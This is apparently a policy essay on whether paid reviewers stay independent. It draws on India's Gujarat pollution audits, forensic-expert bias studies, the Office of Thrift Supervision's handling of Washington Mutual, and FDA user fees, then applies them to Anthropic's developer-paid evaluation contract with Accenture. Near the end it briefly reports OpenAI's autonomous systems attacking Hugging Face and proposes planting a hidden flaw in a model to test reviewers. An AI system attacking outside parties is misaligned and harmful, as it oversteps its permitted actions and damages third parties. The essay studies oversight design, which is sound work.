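| Average gap between auditor and backcheck, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself, its reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed system. The same firms reported more truthfully under the reformed terms, so the reform's effect did not come only from attracting honest auditors.

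The reform also reduced the plants' pollution. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at those in the old one. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28%. The fall was mainly in water pollution, and its size depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

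The dirtiest plants made nearly all the improvement, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The board's penalties probably explain this. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the board's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off power. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, the figure was under 10%. Plants therefore had little reason to fear an honest report of a small violation. The economists put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, though they called these estimates far from definitive.

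The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that the old system was so bad that nobody needed an expensive trial to improve on it. The objection does not undermine the finding, but it limits what one can infer from the 80% figure, which measures improvement in a market where many auditors had not been doing the work at all. AI reviewers presumably do run the tests they report, so a similar reform would have less outright fabrication to remove.

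### Which part of the reform did the work

Every plant in the reformed system got random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and backchecks together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed to the improvement. The economists judged their sample too small to test each part separately. They argue that the parts depend on one another, which is sensible but was not tested. An auditor who got a higher fee but faced no checks could keep the money or share it with the plant. Backchecks would do little if plants could still choose auditors known to be lenient. Random assignment would not help if the fee was too low to pay for the samples.

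Central payment has the least separate evidence behind it. Auditors assigned at random but paid the same fixed fee by the plant might have been just as honest. A central pool that paid whichever auditors the plants picked would probably have failed, as the economists point out, because plants could still have shopped for a favourable report. The equivalent for AI is a levy that reimburses a reviewer chosen by the developer.

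There is more evidence on pay for accuracy. Reported pollution at plants in the reformed system fell gradually during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when the bonuses began. Reports from the old system stayed flat. The bonuses are the most likely cause, but every auditor in the reformed system became eligible at the same time, so no group had the other reforms without the bonus. The researchers had also just shown the auditors their first-year accuracy scores, which alone might have made some of them more careful.

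A more tentative result is that after the colleges began backchecks at plants in the old system, recently checked audit firms reported more accurately at those plants, although the plants still chose and paid them. The firms had apparently realised that someone might check any of their work. If so, backchecks can help even under issuer-pays, which agrees with the research on PCAOB inspections.

### What the regulator kept and what it dropped

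In 2012 the board's leaders approved a new scheme with random assignment, set fees and rechecks by academics. The High Court, which had created the audits, also had to agree, and the changes took effect only in January 2015. Software has assigned the auditors since that March, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant. Plants pay a fixed fee for the audit, according to J-PAL. A summary of the researchers' grant on Grantome describes the payment as central, so the money may pass through a common account. Either way, polluters again fund the audits, but they cannot choose their auditor or set the price.

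J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that the new guidelines required someone to double-check auditors' work. Four years later, 3ie found that officials were still only reading the auditors' reports, not doing backchecks. A former official said the board had adopted the feasible suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie thought the real reason might be a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors.

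The board was still allotting auditors at random in 2020, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders On Allotment Of Environment* (2020). But without backchecks like those that exposed the old system, it cannot easily tell whether the reports are still accurate. An AI law could lead to the same problem, because a regulator can assign reviewers at random with software, but repeating even a fifth of the reviews would take skilled people and a budget that someone has to defend every year.

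Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on versions of Gujarat's scheme but kept their existing rules, under which companies certify their own compliance. Neither state had a pool of established auditors or a court order to build on, as Gujarat did.

The national government has since adopted part of the idea. The Environment Audit Rules, which India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025, require registered auditors to be assigned to projects at random and leave fees to later guidelines. But they also list among an auditor's tasks audits done "upon assignment by the project proponent", the company behind the project. Unless the guidelines specify when each provision applies, companies may try to keep choosing their own auditors. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary from Law and Other Things, also warns that gaps in the allocation of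 authority could undermine auditors' credibility.

### Factory inspections, where the payer changed but the inspector did not

A study of factory labour audits comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays, though it was not an experiment. Clothing, toy and electronics brands hire inspection companies to check whether their suppliers use child labour, lock fire exits or underpay workers. Either the brand or the factory pays for the inspection. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) uses records from one of the largest inspection companies, covering 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

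Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid, 5.9 per audit instead of about 6.5. The analysis compared audits of the same factory over time, so permanent differences between factories cannot explain the gap. The inspection company told the researchers that the brands nearly always decided who would pay, and that the decision didn't depend on a factory's record.

The brands also usually decided which factories to audit, and all the auditors worked for the same company. Much of the control over the auditors therefore seems to have stayed the same when the factory paid. If so, the 8% is a rough estimate of the effect of who pays when little else changes, and it is far smaller than the effect of the whole Gujarat package.

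The number warrants caution because nobody revisited the factories to count the true violations, so an auditor who recorded fewer may have been lenient, or there may have been fewer to find that year. The payer was also only a control variable for Short and colleagues, who were mainly studying other influences on auditors. Some of those influences had effects about as large as the payer's. All-male teams recorded 5% to 7% fewer violations than all-female or mixed teams. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before recorded 4% fewer, and teams with better-trained members recorded more. A buyer of inspections could therefore lose as much information through a poorly composed team as through letting the factory pay.

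### Experts who do not know they are biased

The Gujarat auditors must have known they were inventing readings, but an expert making a judgement can favour a client without knowing it. Courts have long worried about this. *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, distinguishes three ways expert testimony can favour whoever pays for it. The expert may be a hired gun who says what the client wants, may unconsciously try to be a good member of the team, or may sincerely hold the unusual opinion that led the lawyer to pick them.

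Real trials mix all three, since lawyers look for experts who are likely to help them. The psychologists Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues removed the lawyers' choice of expert in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous certain sex offenders were. Some believed the prosecution had hired them, and others believed the defence had. In fact the researchers had hired everyone, and all the experts scored the same four case files, as Big Think explains, so only their beliefs about their client differed.

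Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give the offenders higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The gap was as large as 0.85 standard deviations. It was wider on a checklist that requires experts to judge traits such as lack of remorse than on one based mostly on facts such as age and past convictions, which left them less room to favour a client.

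Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the participants their scores so they could compare them with the others'. Even then, the participants did not see themselves as biased, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. Deliberate leniency is therefore an unlikely explanation for most of them, although a few may have deliberately favored the side that hired them. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, Murrie said he and his colleagues were surprised by how easy the effect was to find.

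### Does a flat fee remove the bias?

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) looked for the same effect in company auditing. The first experiment used 139 professional auditors from a Big Four firm, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors were told that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor who was thinking of buying into it.

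The auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor, even though nobody's pay was at stake and the client was fictional. The participants also had more reason than most to be careful, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen after its collapse and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

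The second experiment put 112 local people in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. They all read the same information about a company for sale. The advisers reported to their clients, then privately gave the experimenters an estimate of the company's true value. To encourage honesty, the experimenters paid advisers extra if their private estimates were close to $14 million, the value a panel of eight professors had set. In a third experiment, every adviser got the same flat fee of $9, and some never met their clients.

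| Average private estimate | Buyer's adviser | Professors | Seller's adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment | $9.8 million | $14 million | $17.6 million |
| Third experiment | $11.3 million | $14 million | $16.5 million |

The advisers could have earned more by putting their clients' interests aside, and most couldn't do it. They knew their role had affected their estimates, but they underestimated how much. In the second experiment, sellers' advisers thought it had raised their estimates by about $0.9 million and buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by $0.1 million, but the two groups' estimates were nearly $8 million apart.

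How the advisers were paid made no clear difference to their private estimates. Some got a flat fee, some a share of the client's gains, and some could hope for future business from the client. Moore and colleagues concluded that working for someone with a known preference biased judgement more than the money did. The finding is not decisive, because the experiment had only 56 advisers divided among three payment schemes and could easily have missed a moderate effect. The advisers had also just helped one side of a negotiation, which an auditor is not supposed to do.

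Money still affected what the advisers said openly. Advisers hoping for future business were less likely than the others to endorse the client's valuation unchanged, and about two-thirds of the changes they proposed made it more extreme. Payment may therefore have shaped what the advisers told clients, while the relationship shaped what they privately believed.

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) offer a theory of how this happens over a career. They call it "moral seduction" and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. On this view, the threat of punishment does little to deter an auditor who sincerely believes that the client's accounts are fine.

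Changing the terms of the work made the Gujarat auditors far more truthful, which is compatible with the results from the accounting cases and offender files because the auditors' misreporting was deliberate. A dust reading leaves little room for sincere error. An auditor who writes down 140 without taking a sample knows what he is doing, and will stop if the risk outweighs the reward. In the accounting cases and offender files, people were asked for an opinion, which they can shade without noticing. Backchecks and bonuses should work well against deliberate misreporting. For unconscious bias, it probably helps more if reviewers do not feel that they work for the firm under review, and random assignment may achieve some of that by giving them a different client.

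*Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?* (Mayhew and Pike, 2004) used laboratory markets to test directly the effect of changing the auditor's client. Participants played managers, investors and auditors, and the experimenters varied who could hire and fire the auditor. They could also measure how often auditors violated their independence, which is almost impossible in real audits. Violations were significantly less common when investors chose the auditor than when managers did. The experiment supports the idea that who chooses the reviewer matters in its own right, but a simplified market with no long relationships can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

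### Reviewers hired by critics

In these experiments, the people working for the other side were not neutral either. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. Murrie's design cannot show which group was closer to the truth, because nobody knew how dangerous the offenders were. The company valuations have a better benchmark, the professors' own valuations. In the second experiment, sellers' advisers were on average $3.6 million above that benchmark and buyers' advisers were $4.2 million below it, so the advisers to the more sceptical side, the buyers, were at least as far from the benchmark.

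An AI reviewer is in a similar position to the buyer's adviser when the client hopes to see a model restricted, as a campaign group, a rival company or a lawyer suing the developer might. This reviewer might rate an ambiguous result as alarming and one hired by the developer might rate it as minor, both sincerely. Letting critics choose the reviewer instead of developers would therefore change the direction of the bias without removing it. Mayhew and Pike's investors are not quite a counterexample, because an investor who might buy a company loses money if the auditor is wrong in either direction. Few users of AI safety reviews have such a balanced interest, although insurers come closer than most.

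### Can anyone backcheck an AI safety finding?

Some AI findings resemble a dust reading in that another team can repeat the measurement. A reviewer may report that a model completed 12 of 40 hacking tasks, or that certain prompts got past its safeguards in 8% of attempts. A second team using the same model, tasks and settings could rerun the test and would probably notice if the first had made up its results. A model's answers vary between runs, but a factory chimney's emissions also vary, and Gujarat's researchers dealt with this by averaging many readings.

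A finding that a model *cannot* do something is much harder to check, because it depends on how skilfully the reviewers test the model, what tools they give it and how long they keep trying. Suppose the second team gets the model to complete 20 of the 40 tasks. The first team may have been lenient, but it may also have been less skilled or had only a week. In Gujarat, auditors and backcheckers used the same equipment and standard procedures, so a large, consistent gap between their results was hard to excuse.

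Other findings have no true value that a second team could measure. Whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release is a judgement about acceptable risk, closer to the accounting cases than to measuring a chimney's emissions. A second reviewer can give another opinion, and a disagreement may be worth investigating, but neither opinion can be used as the correct answer. Paying for accuracy would be risky here, because a bonus for matching the backcheck would reward reviewers for guessing what the other reviewer will say. A reviewer who found something new could lose the bonus for reporting it.

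The small number of AI reviews also weakens deterrence. If an auditor falsifies ten visits and each has a 20% chance of a backcheck, the chance that at least one is checked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. For a reviewer who softens two AI reviews in a year, the chance at the same rate is only 36%. That may still be enough to deter someone, since in the invented example from the first section, staying silent stopped being worthwhile once the chance of exposure reached 12%. But a check exposes a softened report only if the second team can establish that the report was wrong.

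Gujarat could also call on engineering colleges that had the right equipment and no stake in the market. People able to repeat a difficult AI evaluation mostly work for developers, other reviewers or a few government institutes, and they too would need access to the model. Some tests are slow to repeat. Repeating a trial in which novices attempt laboratory tasks would require new volunteers, and the developer might replace the model before the second trial finished.

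Even without an answer key, reviewers can be tested on flaws planted for them to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could train a hidden flaw into a model, send it out for review as if it were an ordinary product, and record who finds and reports it. The test would show how good reviewers are at finding that kind of flaw, though planted flaws may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. To test whether reviewers would also report the flaw against a client's wishes, the regulator would need the client's help in keeping the secret.

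Unconscious bias requires a different precaution. The people who grade a model's answers often don't need to know which developer made the model or who commissioned the review, so a reviewing organisation could hide both from them. The colleagues who negotiate access and write the conclusions would still know both.

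## Supervisors funded by the firms they oversee: the Office of Thrift Supervision and the FDA

Gujarat's factories pay for their pollution audits but cannot choose the auditor. American savings banks also paid a compulsory fee to their regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), but until 2011 they could move to another regulator by changing the kind of licence they held. The OTS could therefore lose banks that funded it, even though its fee was compulsory.

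Drug companies cannot take their fees to another American regulator, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) alone decides which medicines they may sell in the US. But the companies negotiate with the FDA over its performance goals every five years, before Congress renews the fees.

The Office of Thrift Supervision could order a bank to change course, and the FDA could keep a drug off the market, so both had more power than a reviewer who can only write a report. If a levy left even them dependent on the firms that paid it, reviewers of AI safety claims have reason to examine closely how a levy works.

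### A supervisor that banks could leave

Congress created the OTS in 1989, after hundreds of savings institutions had failed, to license and supervise *thrifts*, savings banks that must hold most of their assets in mortgage lending. The OTS was part of the Treasury but relied on fees for its funding. It charged each thrift twice a year based on the size, condition and complexity of its business, according to a 2011 report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Thrifts in poor condition paid more, so in principle the OTS had no financial reason to overstate a thrift's condition.

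But a thrift could become a national bank, under the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), or get a state licence. The OCC also relied on fees, so when a bank switched between the two agencies, its fees went to the new one. Arthur Burns, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had complained in 1974 that regulators were sometimes "played off against one another".

In November 2006 Countrywide Financial, the biggest US mortgage lender, announced that it would move $88.9 billion of assets to a thrift licence, which would put it under the OTS. Until then the OCC had supervised its bank and the Federal Reserve had supervised the parent company. American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006) described the move as a win for the OTS and a loss for the other two. Some people thought Countrywide wanted a more tolerant regulator. The company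 said it preferred dealing with one regulator instead of two, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Countrywide seeks to become savings bank* (2006). After the OTS approved the move, chief executive Angelo Mozilo said it "aligns the regulatory supervision of the company with our strategic objectives", as National Mortgage News reported.

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was looking for firms to supervise. In its *2007 Annual Report*, its director, John Reich, wrote that one of his major goals was to promote the thrift licence to new and existing institutions, and he mentioned a new information booth for banking conferences. Reich later testified that the agency had faced the threat of elimination since Congress created it.

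The OTS's largest source of revenue was Washington Mutual (WaMu), a Seattle thrift with more than $300 billion in assets. From 2003 to 2008, WaMu paid at least $30 million a year in fees, which was 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue. The OTS supervised nearly 800 thrifts, so WaMu paid roughly a hundred times the average.

WaMu probably also paid far more than its supervision cost. Senator Tom Coburn told a Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations hearing in April 2010 that the OTS's examinations of WaMu took the equivalent of 15 full-time employees a year. At $300,000 each including overheads, which is a generous guess, those employees would have cost $4.5 million a year. On that estimate, if WaMu had left, the OTS would have lost more than $25 million a year that it could spend on other work.

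### What the OTS did about Washington Mutual

WaMu failed in September 2008, after depositors withdrew $16.7 billion in a little over a week. Its failure is still the largest of any bank in US history. Since about 2005 the bank had moved from ordinary mortgages into riskier ones, including loans whose borrowers could pay less than the interest each month and let the debt grow. By the end of 2007 it had not verified the borrower's income on half of its subprime loans and 90% of its home equity loans.

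The OTS's examiners recorded 545 problems at WaMu between 2003 and 2008, and 41% were still outstanding when it failed. Yet until February 2008 the OTS rated WaMu 2, or "fundamentally sound", on the regulators' scale from 1 for the soundest banks to 5 for the weakest. Examiners told investigators that it was hard to justify a worse rating while the bank was making money, but the agency's handbook said that profits did not excuse a high exposure to bad loans.

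When the OTS finally lowered the rating to 3, its policy called for a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement on what the bank had to fix. The OTS instead accepted a weaker board resolution, which WaMu had written and which dealt only with the bank's short-term need for cash. The OTS's regional director approved the resolution over his staff's concerns. The memorandum followed in September, about three weeks before WaMu failed.

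In *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General concluded that the OTS should have lowered WaMu's rating sooner and taken formal enforcement action, which it never did. They also criticised the OTS for relying on WaMu's own computer system to track whether the bank had corrected its problems. WaMu was the only thrift that the OTS monitored in this way.

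The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found a habit of deference at the OTS, starting with its director, John Reich. In 2007 Reich cancelled lunch with a colleague to eat with WaMu's chief executive, whose bank he called "my largest constituent". He testified that he had picked up the word while working in Congress and meant nothing improper by it. In July 2008 he emailed the same executive to say that the OTS would require a memorandum, apologising for telling him by email and again at the end of the message. He admitted that anyone looking over their shoulders would probably be surprised that the bank did not already have one.

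In April 2007 the OTS also refused a request from another regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), to check WaMu's loan files against new federal guidance on risky mortgages. The FDIC insures bank deposits, so it stood to lose money if WaMu failed. WaMu had calculated that following the guidance could cut its sales of one profitable type of loan by a third, and its chief risk officer had advised waiting until regulators or public relations forced the bank to comply.

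In DeAngelo's terms, the OTS had little trouble with discovery. Its examiners found the flaws and told the bank about them year after year, but their superiors did not act. Coburn argued that investors would have been better off without the OTS, since they put another $7 billion into WaMu believing that its supervisor was satisfied. The ratings were confidential, but investors could see that the OTS had taken no public action.

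How much the fees explain this is uncertain. According to the Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* (2011), the Senate report blamed the agency's dependence on fees. But in its detailed discussion, the subcommittee called it only "possible" that WaMu's importance to the budget, and the fear that it would switch regulator, had softened the OTS's oversight. Eric Thorson, the Treasury's inspector general, listed the fees among several reasons why regulators might hesitate, and said he did not know which was right.

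Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The OCC had to take over its work by 21 July 2011, according to HousingWire, and the same Act made it harder for banks to switch regulators. National banks and thrifts still pay for their own supervision, because Congress did not replace the fees with taxes.

### Would a different payer have acted sooner?

Regulators without the OTS's incentives also allowed risky lending to continue. The FDIC did not depend on WaMu's goodwill, since a bank of that kind could hardly operate without deposit insurance. It also estimated that WaMu's failure could have cost its insurance fund $41.5 billion. The FDIC had rated WaMu as riskier than the OTS did, but it did not challenge the OTS's rating until 2008, because the risks had not yet turned into losses. It never used its own enforcement powers, because it considered the procedure too cumbersome.

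The FDIC hesitated partly because it lacked access. Under an agreement between the regulators, it had to show that a bank was at heightened risk before its examiners could go in, but it needed to send them in to assess that risk. AI reviewers could face the same problem if a law lets them into a company only after they have evidence of danger.

Countrywide's history also weakens the case against the OTS. The SEC later accused its executives of misleading investors about lending standards that had deteriorated from 2005 to 2007. The OCC and the Federal Reserve supervised Countrywide for most of that time. New Century, one of the largest subprime lenders, had no bank regulator and collapsed in 2007. Reich pointed out that WaMu's failure had cost taxpayers and the insurance fund nothing, because JPMorgan Chase bought the bank. He attributed the failure to two runs on WaMu's deposits and to the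 fall in house prices in California and Florida, where it had made most of its loans.

Thorson testified that after 17 reviews of failed institutions, with 33 more under way, he regarded weak enforcement as common and "not unique to OTS". But his reviews covered the OTS and the OCC, and both depended on fees from banks that could switch regulators. *Neglect and Inaction*, a report by the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer advocacy group, accused both of avoiding actions that might lead a bank to switch to another licence. By contrast, the FDIC's inspector general, Jon Rymer, who had completed 56 reviews, said he had seen enforcement action in many of those cases.

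Two former chief risk officers of WaMu who had dealt with both agencies testified that the OTS was softer than the OCC. Their recollections may be self-serving, but they suggest that fee funding alone was not the problem, since the OCC was also funded by fees. The OTS relied on WaMu for an eighth or more of its revenue, and it had reason to doubt that it would survive losing the bank.

Nearly every regulator probably underestimated the danger while banks were profitable, and the OTS's dependence on WaMu probably made it slower to act on its examiners' findings. A tax-funded OTS might well have missed the crisis too, but it would have had less reason to keep the FDIC away from the loan files.

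### How drug companies pay for drug review

Until 1992, American taxpayers paid for the FDA's reviews of new drugs. The reviews were slow, and both companies and patients' groups complained. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) let the FDA charge companies in return for faster decisions.

Each year the FDA starts from a revenue target in the law and adjusts it for inflation and workload. A fifth of the total comes from companies that submit new applications and the rest from an annual charge on drugs already on sale. If the target were $1.5 billion and the FDA expected 64 full applications, each would cost $300 million ÷ 64, or about $4.7 million, close to the actual fee for 2026. By the early 2020s various industry fees paid for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. The American Action Forum, a think tank, explains that the FDA can collect fees only if public funding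 stays above a set level, which prevents Congress from simply replacing taxes with fees.

A company owes the application fee when it applies, whether or not the FDA approves the drug. This is much better than how credit rating agencies were paid, since they often earned their fee only if the bank liked the rating. A company that resents a rejection also has to return to the FDA with its next drug.

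The companies have more influence as a group. PDUFA expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA and the industry agree on a *commitment letter*, which sets out what the agency will do with the money. Its best-known goals are deadlines for the FDA to decide on 90% of standard applications within 10 months and 90% of priority applications within six. The standard deadline was 12 months until Congress revised the law in 1997, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). The FDA can meet a deadline by either approving or rejecting a drug, and it faces no legal penalty for being late. But if it misses its goals, it has less bargaining power in the next negotiation, and if Congress let the fees lapse, the FDA would lose the money that pays many of its reviewers.

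The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The FDA used the first five years of fees to hire about 600 more staff. Patients who would otherwise have waited more than a year longer for a useful drug gained a great deal, and any harm from the fees has to be weighed against this benefit.

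The extra staff may have mattered more than who paid for them. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and three colleagues found in *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003) that review times depended on the total staff funding from Congress and industry, regardless of its source. If so, tax funding could have shortened reviews just as much, but Congress had not been willing to provide the money. An AI levy may be attractive for the same practical reason.

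### Approvals just before the deadline

In 2008 Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* in the New England Journal of Medicine. They used approval times for all new types of drug that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004 to examine whether the deadlines had changed the timing of decisions. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette (2008) that many approvals now came just before the deadline.

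According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA deadlines compromise drug safety* (2008), drugs approved just before a deadline were two to three times as likely as other drugs to later leave the market for safety reasons. They were also two to seven times as likely to receive an additional "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, and manufacturers were more likely to stop selling them for lack of demand. Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the absolute numbers were small.

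The obvious explanation is that reviewers with a few days left approved drugs they would otherwise have studied for longer. Alternatively, difficult drugs may take longer to review and cause more problems later, whatever the deadline. The pile-up of approvals is good evidence that the deadlines changed when the FDA made its decisions, but weaker evidence that haste made those decisions worse.

The FDA disagreed with the study from the start and was soon preparing a rebuttal, according to Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?*. Agency officials then wrote to the journal that the association between approval just before a deadline and later safety problems disappeared when they repeated the analysis with the FDA's own records. Carpenter's team stood by its main result. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), which Carpenter wrote with other colleagues,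 again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. The link therefore seems more likely than not to be real, though its size is uncertain.

Even if the study is right, it does not show that the FDA favoured the companies because they paid it, since a tax-funded agency with the same deadlines might have made the same mistakes. The fees matter because the deadlines came with them. Carpenter and his co-authors argued for "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines", as Psychiatric Times quotes them, but did not ask Congress to abolish the fees.

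### Negotiating the goals for 2028 to 2032

The current law expires in September 2027, and in 2026 the FDA and the industry negotiated the next version, PDUFA VIII. They took 127 sessions to agree on the commitment letter, according to Orelli (2026), in *BIO 2026*. At one session in March, ten agency staff met seven industry representatives from the trade associations BIO and PhRMA and from companies such as Pfizer, Amgen and Bayer, according to minutes from the FDA (2026). At another, the two sides proposed and accepted changes to individual passages of the letter, according to the FDA's minutes of that session.

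Patient and consumer groups had far less time with the agency. At the sixth public consultation meeting, in April, the FDA gave consumer advocates an overview of an agreement that already existed in outline. They raised concerns about public health outcomes and asked that independent researchers have access to data. According to the FDA, the seventh meeting, in May, lasted half an hour and served to confirm that the negotiations were over.

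The industry could bargain over the price as well as the service. The FDA had wanted to charge companies a $10 million penalty for running their first human trials abroad, as part of the Trump administration's policy of favouring American research. Instead, companies got a discount of about $2 million for running those trials in the United States, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026).

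Most of the goals in the letter concern speed and communication, which are what applicants notice. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes an outside assessment meant to help reduce missed deadlines and avoidable rejections. Nobody benefits from a rejection caused by a misunderstanding about paperwork, but the letter has no matching plan to count approvals the FDA should have refused. It does keep some safety commitments, including support for Sentinel, the system that monitors drugs after approval.

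The letter would also let the FDA extend its decision date once, by three months, while a company responds to problems that inspectors found at a factory. The extension is meant to save applications that the FDA would otherwise reject, but it might also prevent some of the hurried approvals that Carpenter's team described.

The FDA released the letter in August 2026, held a public meeting in September and took written comments until 16 October. It must send the final package to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). Congress then has until the end of September to pass a new law. BIO (2026), which calls itself a lead negotiator of the agreement, has urged Congress to act in time.

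### Three conditions under which a levy fails

A levy stops an individual firm from bargaining over the price of its own review. The experience of the OTS and the FDA suggests that a levy does not make the reviewer independent if the payers can leave, if one payer supplies much of the money, or if the payers bargain over the reviewer's targets. Any one of these can put pressure on the reviewer. A regulator afraid of losing a customer may go easy on that customer, as the OTS apparently did, while one that has promised its payers speed may rush every review. The fee that supports the PCAOB largely avoids all three problems.

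| | OTS | FDA drug review | PCAOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can payers leave? | Yes, by changing licence | Only by giving up the US market | Only by giving up US investors |
| Does one payer dominate? | Yes, WaMu paid 12% to 15% | No, many companies share the cost | No, the largest pays under 5% |
| Do payers bargain over targets? | Not formally | Yes, every five years | No, the board plans its work and the SEC approves the budget |

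An AI levy could easily meet all three conditions for failure. If developers could choose among several licensed reviewers or state regulators, each would have the same reason to be accommodating as the OTS had, so a single body should collect the levy and assign the work. Reliance on one large payer is harder to avoid, because five developers paying equal shares would each supply 20% of the money, more than WaMu did. Public funding or a large reserve would let the reviewer survive the loss of any one of them. Developers will also want firm deadlines, since every week a release is delayed costs them money. They know best how long their own tests take, so they should be able to give evidence about the timetable without negotiating it. A reviewer who finds something worrying in the last week should be able to take more time.

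## Anthropic's contract with Accenture: an AI evaluator paid by the developer

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture would be its first embedded evaluator, an outside evaluator working inside the company. Accenture is a large consulting firm that already did a lot of other business with Anthropic. Anthropic is paying it directly because, as Stanciuc reported, the pooled or government funding Anthropic would prefer did not exist yet.

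### What the two companies agreed

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Its staff will test Anthropic's models and *red-team* them, which means attacking them to find weaknesses. They will also test safeguards and assess the models' alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. Anthropic says employee-like access will let embedded evaluators watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about building and releasing it, and talk directly to staff.

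An evaluator with that access can find problems that a test of the finished model would miss. Apollo Research (2026), in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, cites an incident earlier that year in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose well before the model was finished, so testing the finished model could not have caught it.

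Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. This could include recruitment, training and software that Accenture later uses for other customers. The investment is not a fee or a budget for reviewing Claude, and the companies do not appear to have published the actual fee.

Accenture needs customers to recover its own billion, and when developers pay for evaluation, those customers are a handful of AI companies. It therefore has reason to want Anthropic to renew and Anthropic's competitors to see it as an evaluator they could accept. The investment also gives Accenture more to lose if someone catches it hiding a flaw, because the new business would then be worth little.

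Accenture's role is not exclusive. By 15 October Anthropic had started giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit evaluator. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. If one evaluator plays down a flaw, another may still report it. But having several evaluators also makes it easier for Anthropic to drop any one of them.

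### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

In December 2025 Anthropic and Accenture announced a multi-year alliance with its own unit, the Accenture Anthropic Business Group. eWeek's *Accenture and Anthropic Launch Massive AI Partnership* (2025) reported that the alliance centres on Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. ContentGrip's *Accenture bets big on Claude AI with Anthropic in new enterprise play* reported that Accenture planned to train 30,000 of its staff on Claude, including thousands of engineers who install AI systems for clients. Anthropic has also described joint work for financial firms, health companies and government agencies. By September 2026 Accenture was Anthropic's evaluator, its sales partner and the customer with the largest deployment of Claude Code.

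Accenture's other Claude business may matter more to it than the evaluation fee, much as consulting income may have mattered to Arthur Andersen at Enron. Suppose, with invented figures, that the evaluation contract is worth $20 million in future profit to Accenture and the rest of its Claude business is worth $400 million. A damaging report adds a 50% chance of losing the contract and a 5% chance of losing the rest. Such a report would cost Accenture an average of $10 million from the contract and $20 million from the other business. If an independent fund hired and paid the evaluator, only the $10 million loss would be removed. Anthropic's preferred solution, pooled or government money, would therefore address only part of the conflict.

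Investors evidently liked the deal, as Accenture's shares rose 7% in after-hours trading, according to Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026). Nobody can tell how much of this came from the evaluation work and how much from hopes of closer ties with Anthropic, but Accenture's managers now know that investors would probably notice a falling-out between the companies.

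Accenture has some incentive to be honest, because a firm that installs Claude for banks and governments will get some of the blame if Claude fails them. That gives it good reason to find flaws that would hurt its clients, but less reason to look for flaws that would mainly hurt everyone else, such as a model's ability to help someone make a weapon.

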